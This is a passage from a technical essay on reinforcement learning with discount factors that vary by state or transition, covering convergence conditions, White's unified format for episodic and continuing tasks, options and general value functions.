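On the cliff, each time the agent stays high, the walk would end with probability 1/2. An agent that always tries to stay high collects 25 per step for an average of two steps, or 50 in total. On the low path it collects 10 per step for an average of ten steps, or 100 in total. We could also keep a constant discount of 0.9 and let the walk continue with probability γ(t)/0.9, which is 5/9 for staying high.

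A constant discount is standardly interpreted as a constant chance of stopping at each step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give random shutdowns and engine failures as examples of stopping, but warn that a constant discount may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or action. *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* (2023) notes that a process with this dependence can't in general be translated into one with a constant discount. This is why *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) calls undiscounted reward "strictly more expressive" than discounted reward, which it treats as the special case where every state has the same chance of stopping.

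*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) makes the opposite conversion, from termination to discounting. Its agent accumulates costs, and the probability that the run is terminated depends on the total so far. The paper adds this total to the state and uses the probability of survival as a state-dependent discount.

An agent also has more to learn when stopping replaces discounting, because it generally has to estimate the stopping probability from experience, whereas a discount is usually known (*Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs*).

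The substitution works only under two conditions. First, no factor may exceed one, because a discount of 1.2 would require the process to continue with probability 1.2. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, interpret such factors as transition rates instead of probabilities. In a growing population, for example, one individual can have 1.2 successors on average. If total growth stays bounded under every policy, their method converts the model into an ordinary one with a constant discount, though the conversion changes the transition probabilities and rescales utilities by starting state.

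Second, stopping must have utility zero. The bakery owner's plan to sell half her business for 1 and then expand is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. Suppose that instead of keeping a half share, she keeps full ownership but faces a 50% chance that the bakery closes. If closure is worth 0 to her, the plan is still worth 6. If closure is as bad as losing 20, the plan is worth 1 + 5 − 10 = −4, and she would rather do nothing. The condition is less strict when every plan is certain to stop eventually. Stopping can then have any utility k, provided it is the same for every ending, because this adds k to the utility of every plan and changes no preference.

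### Rewards that are already discounted

The second substitute keeps the environment but changes the rewards. Bowling and colleagues use it when the preferences belong to a designer and a separate agent does the learning. The designer could send the agent two signals, a reward and a discount. They prefer to keep the standard arrangement, in which the agent receives a single number, so the designer multiplies each reward by all past discounts before sending it:

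rᵢ = γ(t₁)γ(t₂)…γ(tᵢ₋₁) r(tᵢ).

The agent then adds up what it receives without further discounting. An agent that stays on the high path receives 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, for a total of 50.

The same transition now gives different rewards at different times, so the rewards are no longer Markov. As with Pitis's combined objectives, the fix is to add a running product to the state, here the product D of all past discounts, which starts at 1. Each transition then gives a reward of D × r(t) and changes D to D × γ(t), and the best achievable total from state s is D × U*(s). Multiplying by a positive D doesn't change any ranking, so the agent could in principle choose well without knowing D.

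Learning without D is harder. If the agent steps down from the high path at once, D is 0.9 when it reaches the middle, and the rest of the descent contributes 0.9 × 80 = 72 to the return. If it waits three steps first, D is 0.5³ × 0.9, or about 0.11, and the same descent contributes 9. An agent that tracks only which path it is on would record returns of 72 and 9 from the same state under the same policy. Its estimate for the middle path would depend on how long it usually waited before stepping down.

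*Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) also enlarges the state this way, but does so because the agent applies a nonlinear utility function to its total cost. The added number is between 0 and 1 and is multiplied by the discount factor at every step.

The enlarged problem can have infinitely many states. The cliff has three, but each further step on the high path produces a new value of D. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer's states to contain extra information, such as a finite-state machine that tracks part of the past, but no finite machine can store every value of D exactly. The rewards also become tiny. After 30 steps on the high path, D is less than one billionth, so an agent that learns from rounded or noisy rewards could barely detect how its next actions affect them.

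### Using the varying discount directly

A designer who knows the discount function often doesn't need a substitute. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) replaces the constant discount in a Markov decision process with a function of the state, the action and the next state. The standard results about optimal policies still hold if every discount is at most some fixed number below 1, which is 0.9 for the cliff.

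Existing learning algorithms can also handle a discount that varies by state, at least when it stays below one. *AdaGamma* (2026) learns a discount for each state and adds it to SAC and PPO, two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms, by changing only the target toward which they adjust their value estimates. The method gave better tradeoffs between reward and cost in tasks with safety constraints, and positive results in a four-week test at JD Logistics, a delivery company. Its discounts are tools for better learning, so these results aren't evidence of what anyone prefers.

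## Must the discount stay below one?

The affine argument shows only that each discount is positive. A discount above one means that the transition makes later choices matter more. Suppose the bakery owner buys an identical bakery next door for 3 and runs both the same way. This purchase has reward −3 and discount 2. It raises the value of expanding from 10 to 17 and the value of carrying on from 4 to 5, so the difference between them doubles from 6 to 12. Problems arise only if such differences can keep growing forever.

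### The argument for a ceiling of one

Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) derived nearly the same recursion as Pitis, but concluded that no discount can exceed one. As Pitis reconstructs their argument, they assume that every trajectory, including infinite ones, has a utility, that all these utilities lie within fixed bounds, and that any sequence of transitions counts as a trajectory.

Suppose a transition t has a discount m above one. If its reward r is not zero, repeating t forever would be worth r + mr + m²r + …, which diverges. If its reward is zero, take any trajectory τ whose utility is not zero and put t in front of it n times. The result is worth mⁿu(τ), whose magnitude grows without bound as n increases. With m = 1.2 and u(τ) = 1, ten repetitions give about 6.2 and fifty give about 9,100.

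Boundedness is a strong assumption, since even undiscounted reward totals can grow without limit. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh set no bound on the utilities of their finite trajectories, so the argument doesn't apply to their theorem.

The argument also assumes that transitions can repeat, as they naturally do in streams of consumption, where a person can consume the same amount every year. In an environment with states, a transition can follow itself only if it ends where it began. Someone on the cliff steps from the high path to the middle at most once, so a discount of 1.2 on that step would not make any utility diverge. Utility also doesn't diverge for the agent that walks between two rooms with discounts of 1.8 and 0.45, because each round trip multiplies later utility by 0.81. In environments with states, bounded utilities therefore rule out loops whose discounts multiply to more than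 one, but a single discount can still exceed one.

Pitis replies that the preferences in his framework rank prospects, so we can value a trajectory only by adding up its discounted rewards, and that sum need not converge. He adds that even if we required bounded utilities for every plausible trajectory, the requirement wouldn't cover impossible repetitions, such as a chess game in which every move is e4.

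Horizon continuity still limits m for any transition t that the agent can repeat at will. Each further repetition of t multiplies by m the difference in value between repeating t forever and eventually doing something else, so m must be below one unless that difference was zero to begin with.

### The walker who may stumble

In the supplement to his paper, Pitis changes the cliff example so that a walker who tries to stay on the high path slips down to the middle half of the time. The reward for trying is still 25, but the discount is now 1.2. After slipping, the walker steps down to the low path at once, which is worth 80. If U is the utility of always trying to stay high, then

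U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6U,

so U = 182.5. Stepping down voluntarily is still worth 70, so the walker should try to stay high.

We can check this by listing the possible walks. A walk with n attempts, the last ending in a slip, is worth 205 × 1.2ⁿ − 125 and has probability 1/2ⁿ.

| Attempts, including the slip | Probability | Utility of the walk | Contribution to U |
|---|---|---|---|
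| 1 | 1/2 | 121 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 170.2 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,144 | 1.1 |
| 20 | about one in a million | 7,734 | 0.007 |

The utilities have no upper limit, but the probabilities fall faster than the utilities rise, so the average is finite.

If the chance of slipping is p, the equation becomes

U = 25 + 1.2((1 − p)U + 80p).

Each successful attempt multiplies the weight of the future by 1.2 and happens with probability 1 − p. The expected total is finite only if 1.2(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1/6. At p = 0.2, U is 1,105. At p = 0.1, the recursion still has a solution, −432.5, but this can't be the plan's utility because every walk the plan can produce has positive utility. The recursion alone doesn't guarantee a meaningful value, so horizon continuity is needed to exclude such cases.

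The chess reply doesn't apply to this example. A walker can stay on the high path for any finite number of steps, so the utilities of the possible walks are unbounded, and anyone who requires them to be bounded must reject the example. To accept it, we have to rely on the first reply and judge the whole random process instead of each walk.

### Long-run discounting as a property of a matrix

For a given policy, let G be the matrix whose entry for states s and s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ multiplied by the discount. For the walker who tries to stay high and steps down after a slip, it is:

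| From | To high | To middle | To low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

If u and r list the utilities and rewards by state, the recursion is u = r + Gu, and unrolling it gives

u = r + Gr + G²r + G³r + ….

Each row of Gⁿ sums to the expected product of the first n discounts from that state. From the high path, these sums are 1.2, 1.26, 1.24, 1.18, 1.10, 1.02 and 0.93 for n from 1 to 7, so the weight on the future rises at first and then falls.

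By Pitis's Theorem 4, Gⁿ goes to zero for every policy that depends only on the current state, which is what long-run discounting means in an environment with finitely many states. The proof compares following the policy forever with following it for n steps and then switching to another policy. The difference in utility is Gⁿ times the initial difference between the two policies. This product goes to zero by horizon continuity, and if the initial differences span the space, Gⁿ itself must go to zero.

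The theorem's stated condition is slightly too weak for this last step. It requires the policies' utilities to span the whole space, but the proof needs their differences to span it. On the low path of the cliff, only one future is possible, so a reward of −100 and a discount of 2 give the correct utility of 100, as do a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.9. The utilities span the space, but the powers of G grow when the discount is 2. The preferences don't determine this discount, so we can choose 0.9.

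The powers of a matrix go to zero exactly when its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. The matrix above has zeros below its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0.6, 0 and 0.9, and its spectral radius is 0.9. If the chance of slipping is p, the first entry becomes 1.2(1 − p), which is below one only when p is above 1/6, the same threshold as before.

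### What economists require

Economists often use discount factors above one. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* cites historical evidence that real interest rates are negative about a third of the time. When the rate is negative, the discount factor 1/(1 + interest rate) is larger than one.

*Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) studies discounts that depend on an outside condition, such as the interest rate, which changes at random and which the agent can't influence. Its requirement, eventual discounting, is that for some number of steps n, the expected product of the next n discounts is below one from every starting condition. With finitely many conditions, we can form a matrix by multiplying each discount by the probabilities of moving to the next condition. Eventual discounting holds exactly when the spectral radius of this matrix is below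 one.

One of their examples, a 2011 model of government spending, has the same form as the stumbling walker example. The discount starts at 1.02. At each step it stays there with probability p and otherwise drops permanently below one. The requirement is 1.02p < 1, which holds easily because the model uses values of p up to 0.82. In another model, the discount moves between 0.95 and 1.04, and the spectral radius is 0.9996, just below the limit of one.

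Benthall and Lujan summarize the requirement as a discount below one "on average in the long run". This is too loose if it means the average of the individual discounts. Suppose the discount is 1.1 half of the time and 0.7 the other half, averaging 0.9. If each step's discount is drawn independently, the expected product of n discounts is 0.9ⁿ. But if the discount changes with a probability of 1% per step, the spectral radius is about 1.09 and the expected product grows without limit. The product still shrinks to zero along almost every path, but rare long runs at 1.1 give products large enough to dominate the average. Stachurski and Zhang likewise find that more persistent and more volatile discounts make the requirement harder to meet.

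When rewards are bounded and eventual discounting holds, they prove (with some continuity conditions if there are infinitely many states) that:

- The Bellman equation, which sets each state's value to the best available reward plus discounted future value, has exactly one bounded, continuous solution.
- An optimal policy exists, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses an action that achieves the maximum in that equation.
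- Value iteration, which applies the equation repeatedly, and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, both converge.

The main difference from constant discounting is that a single sweep of value iteration can increase the largest error, and only a long enough series of sweeps is certain to reduce it. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) treats the case of finitely many outside conditions, using a fixed-point theorem with a separate error for each condition.

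Stachurski and Zhang leave open the case where the agent's actions affect the discount, as they do for the walker. *Dynamic Programming* covers that case for finitely many states and actions. It uses a matrix whose entry for each pair of states is the largest value, over all actions, of the transition probability times the discount. If the spectral radius of this matrix is below one, an optimal policy exists and both algorithms converge, with policy iteration reaching an exact optimum in finitely many steps. For the stumbling walker, the matrix again has zeros below the diagonal, and its diagonal entries are 0.6, 0.875 and 0.9, so its spectral radius is 0.9 and the condition holds. For an agent that knows the transition probabilities, this result supplies part of the convergence analysis that Pitis leaves to future work.

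### Learning the value of one policy

In temporal-difference learning, an agent estimates values from experience. After each transition, it moves its estimate for the state it left toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the state it entered. White replaces the constant discount in this rule with that transition's discount.

Her analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, discounts between 0 and 1, and a policy that visits each state with a stable long-run frequency. The policy must also sometimes make a transition with a discount below one, and a further condition applies when the designer cares about only some of the states. Under these assumptions, the spectral radius of G is below one. One discounted transition is enough because the policy keeps returning to it.

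Many agents can't store a separate value for every state, so they estimate values with a formula that has fewer parameters. White measures the distance between two sets of estimates by their root-mean-square difference, weighted toward states the policy visits often. If the expected update multiplies this distance by at most s < 1, the error of the learned estimates is at most 1/(1 − s) times the smallest error the formula allows.

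The factor s also depends on the trace parameter λ, which determines how far the agent looks beyond the next step before relying on its estimates. For a constant discount γ, the bound reduces to the known value (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ). White calculated s for a random policy in a simulated taxi task, where discounts also mark the end of an episode:

| λ | s with episodic discounts | 1/(1 − s) | s with a constant 0.99 |
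|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989 | 91 | 0.990 |
| 0.9 | 0.903 | 10 | 0.908 |
| 0.99 | 0.483 | 1.9 | 0.497 |

Looking further ahead tightens the bound much more than the episodic discounts do.

### Where the contraction fails

Under White's assumptions, s can equal one, although she states that it is below one. Suppose an agent moves around a loop of three states, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, with discounts of 1, 1 and 0. Let λ = 0, and let the estimates for states 2 and 3 each be too high by 1. After one update of all three states, the estimates for states 1 and 2 are too high by 1 instead. The distance is unchanged, so s = 1 and the bound is infinite. The values still exist, and three updates remove every error. Her proof works only if the policy sometimes enters each state through a transition with a discount below one, but her assumption requires only one such transition somewhere.

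Emphatic temporal-difference learning avoids the problem by giving a state more weight when other estimates depend on its estimate. In the loop, the weights of states 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, and each update multiplies the distance by at most about 0.82. White proves that this weighting gives a contraction even when λ varies by transition.

With the ordinary weighting, a varying λ can stop the update from being a contraction even if the discount is constant. Her example has two states, each equally likely to come next, and a discount of 0.99. λ is 0.9 on entering the first state and 0 on entering the second. One update can then multiply the distance between two value estimates by about 1.27. Repeated updates still converge if the agent stores a separate value for each state, because the update's spectral radius is about 0.98.

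### Learning which policy is best

These results concern one policy at a time. To find the best policy, an agent must also consider policies that avoid discounted transitions, for example by moving back and forth between two states when the discount is one in both directions. The expected return of such a policy may not be finite.

*Transition Based Discount Factor for Model Free Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) avoids this difficulty by requiring every discount to be strictly below one. It studies Q-learning, which updates the value of an action by assuming the best next action will follow, and SARSA, which uses the next action the agent actually chooses. Both converge to the optimal values when there are finitely many states and actions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For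 SARSA, random exploration must also fade over time.

In the taxi experiment, Q-learning needed about 481 episodes with varying discounts and 563 with a constant one, while SARSA needed 496 and 683. But the discounts can change which policy is best. In a grid task with a cliff along one edge, lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.7 for some moves to the right made Q-learning choose a safer route through that part of the grid. Every step in this task has a negative reward, so a smaller discount reduces the total penalty counted for the rest of the journey.

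Their proof for Q-learning extends to some discounts above one. It relies on a general theorem that lets us measure each state's error on a different scale, although they use the same scale everywhere. For the stumbling walker, suppose we divide errors on the high path by 2 and leave the others unchanged. If no scaled error is larger than 1, the error is at most 2 on the high path and at most 1 on the middle path. An update for trying to stay high then has an expected error of at most 1.2(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.8, or 0.9 after scaling. Every other action also reduces the largest scaled error to at most 0.9. Q-learning therefore converges here despite the discount of 1.2, as long as the walker keeps restarting on the high path. Suitable scales exist whenever the condition from *Dynamic Programming* holds.

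This guarantee requires a separate value for each state and action. Suppose the agent instead uses a single estimate w for both of the rooms with discounts of 1.8 and 0.45. It visits the rooms equally often, so its average target is the average reward plus 1.125w. If w and the average reward are both positive, updates tend to increase w, and the estimate diverges. On the original scale, where both discounts are 0.9, the average target is the average reward plus 0.9w, and the estimate converges. Whether this agent can learn therefore depends on the choice of scale, which can't be inferred from its behavior.

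## How does one discount function cover episodes, continuing tasks and options?

A discount expresses how much an agent cares about what comes after a transition. A discount of zero can mark the end of a task, because an agent that gives no weight to later rewards treats the current transition as the last one. White uses the discount to specify episodic tasks, continuing tasks and options in a single format, without changing the environment.

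### A task on top of fixed dynamics

White keeps the environment and the task apart. The environment has only states, actions and transition probabilities. A task adds four items:

- a set of policies, which can be a single policy to evaluate or every policy the agent is able to learn
- a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition
- a discount γ(s, a, s′) from 0 to 1 for each transition
- an interest i(s) of at least 0 for each state, which measures how important the state is for the task

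Suppose one robot in an office has to find the kitchen and another has to find the conference room. They share the same floor plan and wheel physics, but each has its own rewards and discounts. If a robot always starts from the lobby, the designer can set the interest to 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

### The three-state chain

White's main example is a chain of three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, in which the agent moves left or right and receives −1 at every step. A run starts in s₁ and ends when the agent moves right from s₃.

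The classical model adds a fourth, absorbing state after s₃, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of 0. This gives the correct return, but the agent can never start another run. In practice, the software moves the agent back to s₁ in a step outside the model. Pitis also represents the end of an episode with a terminal state that repeats forever.

White instead makes the move from s₃ to s₁ an ordinary transition with discount 0, and gives every other transition a discount of 1. Moving right from s₃ is then worth −1 + 0 × v(s₁) = −1, whatever happens in the next run. The direct route from s₁ is worth −3, which is correct.

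Learning algorithms need no special case for the last step. In temporal-difference learning, the estimate for s₃ moves toward −1, which is the reward plus 0 times the estimate for s₁. Many of these algorithms also keep a trace, a fading record of recently visited states whose estimates are adjusted in each update. The trace is multiplied by the discount, among other factors, so a discount of zero clears it. Programs for episodic tasks usually clear the trace in a separate step, which White describes as error-prone.

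Both descriptions of pole balancing also fit this format. In each, a new attempt begins after a fall, with the pole upright again. The episodic version has a discount of 1 everywhere except at a fall, where it is 0. The continuing version has a constant discount below 1, even at a fall.

### Why the discount belongs to the transition

Earlier work attached the discount to the state that the agent enters. This doesn't work for the chain unless we add a state. If entering s₁ has discount 0, the run also ends when the agent moves left from s₂. If entering s₃ has discount 0, the run ends one step too early, and moving right from s₃ no longer ends it.

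White considers a policy that moves right with probability 0.75. If we suppose that moving left from s₁ leaves the agent where it is, the actions have these values:

| Action | Zero on the transition from s₃ to s₁ | Zero on entering s₁ | Zero on entering s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from s₃ | −1 | −1 | −4.11 |
| Left from s₃ | −4.70 | −3.15 | −2.78 |
| Right from s₂ | −2.93 | −2.54 | −1 |
| Left from s₂ | −6.04 | −1 | −4.11 |

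The errors also change what an agent learns to do. With the zero on s₁, the best behavior is to keep pushing left against the end of the chain, because each push counts as a complete run with a total of −1. With the zero on s₃, the agent moves back and forth between s₂ and s₃ and never leaves. (White's simulated taxi gets stuck in a similar way.)

A state-based discount does work if we put an extra state s₄ between s₃ and s₁ and set the discount to 0 on entering it. White proves that this works in general. For every state s, action a and next state s′, we add a state that the agent passes through on its way from s to s′, and we attach the discount to that state. The original states keep their values, and the agent visits them in the same proportions as before, although it now spends half its time in the added states.

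With n states and |A| actions, this can add as many as |A|n² states. That is 18 for the chain, counting impossible transitions, and 4 million for an environment with 1,000 states and four actions. The added states also need suitable features, or the agent will use some of its limited capacity learning their values. Two tasks with different discounts generally need different added states, so they no longer share one environment.

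The discount can be random, and White shows that only its average for a given transition affects the values. For example, if a transition ends the task with probability 0.9 and otherwise continues it without discounting, the values are the same as with a fixed discount of 0.1 on that transition, which is a soft termination.

### A zero discount violates the strict axioms

The zero discount that ends an episode creates a problem for the derivations from preferences. In this example, the episode ends on the transition from s₃ to s₁. Let L be the plan to go straight to the exit in the next episode, and M the plan to push left once before doing so. In s₁, L is worth −3 and M is worth −4, so the agent prefers L. Before that transition, in s₃, both plans are worth −1 + 0 = −1, so the agent is indifferent between them.

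Memorylessness rules this out because it requires t·M to be at least as good as t·L exactly when M is at least as good as L, and here only the first holds. Pitis's dynamic consistency rules it out too, because any strict preference that holds after an action must also hold before it. Both theorems therefore yield only positive discounts, which excludes the zero that White uses to end an episode.

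The agent never reverses a preference in this example, since it only goes from indifference to preference. But from the start of the first run, rewards in later runs don't count. A policy that goes straight to the exit once and then pushes left forever is worth −3, the same as one that goes straight to the exit in every run. Bowling and colleagues observe that an objective can be episodic if the discount is zero infinitely often, but they compare policies by adding up rewards from the beginning of the first run, which can't separate these two. To separate them, we have to judge the agent again at the start of each run, or consider only policies that depend only on the current state and so behave the same way in every run.

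### Three ways to allow a zero

The first way is to ensure that nothing of value follows the last transition. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem, a transition's multiplier is arbitrary if every future after it is exactly as good as stopping. A transition into an absorbing state with no rewards meets this condition, so its multiplier can be 1 rather than 0. Their model also lets an interaction terminate on a transition. If termination there is certain, there are no later futures to rank. Both versions satisfy the axioms, but they lose the advantage of White's version, which keeps the next run in the model.

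We can instead weaken memorylessness to a single direction:

if L is at least as good as M, then t·L is at least as good as t·M.

Because preferences are complete, this is equivalent to requiring that any strict preference for t·L over t·M remains after t happens. The chain satisfies this version because t·L and t·M are equally good.

The affine argument still works. As before, let v(L) = u(t·L), so that v(L) is the average of v over the lottery's outcomes. If two lotteries are equally good, each is at least as good as the other, so they remain equally good when t comes first. For example, if a future is exactly as good as a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, this is still true after t. So v must again have the form r(t) + m(t)u. The multiplier m(t) can be zero but not negative, because the better of two futures can't become the worse one when t comes first. Conversely, every non-negative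 multiplier satisfies the weaker axiom.

Keeping only this direction of the axiom also repairs the equivalence that Bowling and colleagues state for all γ(t) ≥ 0, which fails at γ(t) = 0 under the two-way axiom. Pitis's proof that some optimal policy depends only on the current state still holds, because it uses only the direction we kept. Keeping only the opposite direction would not help. If t·L being at least as good as t·M implied that L is at least as good as M, then indifference before t would again imply indifference after it.

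Bowling and colleagues take a third approach, which is to include zero in the permitted range. When γ(t) = 0, the two probabilities in Temporal γ-Indifference are 1 and 0, and the axiom becomes

t·L is exactly as good as t·M, for all L and M.

This accurately describes a transition that ends a task, but it gives no independent reason to allow one. The one-directional axiom gives a better reason, because it keeps the most attractive part of consistency over time, which is that the agent never abandons a plan it strictly preferred. Its drawback is that before t, the agent would agree without compensation to follow M in the next run, and after t it would regret having agreed.

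A designer who wants to keep the strict axioms can also use a very small positive discount. With a discount of 0.001 on the last transition of the chain, the best policy is worth about −3.003 instead of −3, and the agent ranks plans for the next run the same way before and after that run starts.

### Continuing tasks and average reward

For a continuing task, practitioners often care about average reward, the reward per step in the long run. Under a constant discount, White relates it to discounted value as follows. Take a policy that visits each state with a stable long-run frequency, and average both sides of

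v(s) = r(s) + γE[v(s′)]

over those frequencies. The agent enters each state as often as it occupies it, so the average value of the next state equals the average value of the current one. Calling this average V and the average reward R, we get V = R + γV, so

V = R/(1 − γ).

A constant discount multiplies the average reward by the same number for every policy. White concludes that the same policy maximizes the average reward with or without this multiplier.

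This conclusion depends on weighting the states by each policy's own frequencies. Suppose an agent in state A can stay for a reward of 1, or go to state B for a reward of 3. From B it can only return to A, with a reward of −2. At γ = 0.5, the two policies have these values:

| Policy | Average reward | Value from A | Value from B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
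| Go back and forth | 0.5 | 2.67 | −0.67 | 1 |

Going back and forth is better from both states, but its average value is lower because it spends half its time in B. An agent that maximizes its return from its current state will therefore choose the policy with the lower average reward. At γ = 0.9, this conflict disappears because, starting from A, staying there is worth 10 and going back and forth is worth about 6.3.

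If discounts vary, the formula itself fails. Consider an agent that repeats one of two actions forever in a single state:

| Action | Reward | Discount | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

The second action has twice the average reward but less than half the value. The derivation fails because we can no longer take γ outside the average.

Replacing γ with the average discount doesn't help. Suppose an agent alternates between two states and receives 1 on leaving the first and 0 on leaving the second. If the discounts on these two transitions are 0.9 and 0.5, the average value is about 1.36. If we swap the discounts, it is about 1.73. The average reward is 0.5 and the average discount is 0.7 in both cases, so a formula based only on these averages can't give both values.

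### When nothing is discounted

If every discount is 1, the total reward of a continuing task can be infinite. Bowling and colleagues avoid infinite totals by comparing policies over longer and longer finite periods. Let Vₙ be a policy's expected total reward over the first n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if its Vₙ is at least as large for every n from some N onward. A policy that earns 2 per step is therefore better than one that earns 1 per step.

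They prove that a policy with a higher average reward always wins this comparison. The difference between the two totals grows roughly in proportion to n, so it eventually outweighs any early disadvantage. If the averages are equal, an early advantage can still decide the comparison. The rewards 5, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … both average 1, but the first total is always ahead by 4. More generally, they define a policy's bias as the limit of its total reward minus n times its average reward. When two policies have the same average reward and both limits exist, the one with the higher bias wins.

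Some pairs of reward streams remain unranked. Here are two whose rewards repeat every four steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in stream A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward in stream B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total of B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A's total is larger after steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and B's is larger after steps 3, 7, 11 and so on. Neither total stays at least as large as the other, so neither stream is at least as good as the other. Both average 1/2, and neither has a bias because the limit that defines it doesn't exist. With any constant discount γ below 1, A's value is higher by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

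The gap doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, because completeness there concerns lotteries over finite histories, and a complete ranking of those doesn't guarantee a complete ranking of policies that run forever. Bowling and colleagues use the same eventual comparison for goals and for rewards, so goals and rewards leave the same pairs of policies unranked.

Pitis's axioms exclude average-reward goals. If an agent follows a good policy for n steps and then a bad one forever, its average reward equals the bad policy's, however large n is. Following the good policy forever gives a higher average, so horizon continuity fails.

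### Options as tasks

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced options in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* to let an agent reason about extended behavior, such as walking to a door, instead of single steps. An option consists of a policy, a set of states where it may start, and a probability β(s′) of stopping on arrival in each state s′.

White turns an option into a task by using the environment's rewards, setting the interest to 1 in the states where the option may start and to 0 elsewhere, and setting

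γ(s, a, s′) = 1 − β(s′).

The discount on reaching the door is 0 if the option always stops there and 0.5 if it stops there half the time. White's format also allows degrees of interest between 0 and 1, and stopping rules that depend on the whole transition.

If the environment already has a discount γ, the two factors multiply, and the option's discount is γ(1 − β(s′)). This product appears in the usual recursion for an option's reward, as given for example in *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017):

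R(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s)(1 − β(s′))R(s′),

where r(s) and p(s′ | s) are the expected reward and the transition probabilities under the option's policy. That paper also lets an agent learn about one stopping rule while it executes the option with another, since the rule being learned affects only the estimates.

### A finished option is one long transition

To plan with an option, an agent needs to know the option's total reward and the discount it applies to what follows. Suppose an option takes exactly three steps, each with reward 1 and an environment discount of 0.9. By the rule for joining transitions, its total reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and its discount is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it ends in a state worth 20, starting it is worth 2.71 + 0.729 × 20 = 17.29. *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* (2015) stores such rewards and discounts in a matrix for each option, so multiplying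 two options' matrices gives the matrix for running one after the other.

An option's duration can be random. If the option stops after each step with probability 1/2, its expected discounted reward R satisfies R = 1 + 0.45R, which gives about 1.82. Its expected discount m satisfies m = 0.45 + 0.45m, which gives about 0.82. An option that always lasts two steps has the same average duration but a slightly smaller discount, 0.9² = 0.81.

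Options make discounts vary even when the discount per step is constant. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) gives each trajectory its own discount, which under a fixed γ is γ raised to the trajectory's length. If γ is 0.9 and an option can end at a door after one step or in a corridor after three, its discount is 0.9 when it ends at the door and 0.729 when it ends in the corridor.

The standard model of an option multiplies these discounts by the probabilities of the end states. Here it assigns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the door and 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.3645 to the corridor. The two numbers add up to 0.8145 instead of 1 because of the discount for delay, so *The Termination Critic* (2019) calls the result a sub-probability distribution. An agent can use these numbers to compare options with single actions. For each choice, it multiplies the value of each possible end state by that state's number,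 adds up the results and the choice's reward, and then picks the choice with the largest total.

If we treat this option as a single action, its discount depends on where it ends. Memorylessness allows such a discount, but Pitis's dynamic consistency does not, so his theorem doesn't cover an option that takes different times to reach different places.

### What the end state is worth

White's version of an option counts only the rewards until the option stops. This is enough when the policy is already fixed, because the planner adds the discounted value of the end state separately. When the agent still has to learn the policy, counting only those rewards can lead to a poor choice.

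Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step, without discounting, and an option may stop at either of two doors. The near door is two steps away and leads to a room worth 0. The far door is five steps away and leads to a room worth 10. The near door is better if we count only the rewards along the way (−2 versus −5), but the far door is better once we add the values of the rooms (5 versus −2).

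We can correct this by adding a stopping value z(s′), which the agent receives if the option stops in s′. The stopping value doesn't require a fifth item in White's format, because we can include it in the reward:

r(s, a, s′) + β(s′)z(s′).

In this formula, z counts as part of the last reward. When the environment has a discount γ, z(s′) must equal γ times the value of s′ for the option's total to match the original task. For the three-step option that ends in a state worth 20, the stopping value is 18. It is discounted like the third reward, so it contributes 0.81 × 18 = 14.58, which equals 0.729 × 20.

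### General value functions

A task with its own reward and its own way of ending doesn't have to concern the agent's actual goal. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, use such tasks to represent a robot's knowledge of its surroundings. Their system consists of many small learners, called demons. Each demon estimates a general value function, the expected answer to one question about the future. Four functions define the question: a policy, a reward, a terminal reward z and a termination function γ(s). On arrival in state s, reward stops accumulating with probability 1 − γ(s).

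In a game, a reward of 1 per move and a terminal reward of 0 make the value equal to the expected number of remaining moves. In a race, one demon's count could end at the halfway point and another's when the racer comes home for dinner. These endings are only part of the question, so the race continues after the halfway point, just as the agent in White's chain continues from s₁ after a discount of 0.

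Demons can also use one another's predictions. One demon can learn how likely the robot is to bump into something within a few seconds of random movement, which indicates how near it is to an obstacle. Another can use this estimate as its terminal reward to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle when it reaches the end of a wall. The demons learn in parallel from the same stream of experience, although most of them learn about policies that the robot is not currently following.

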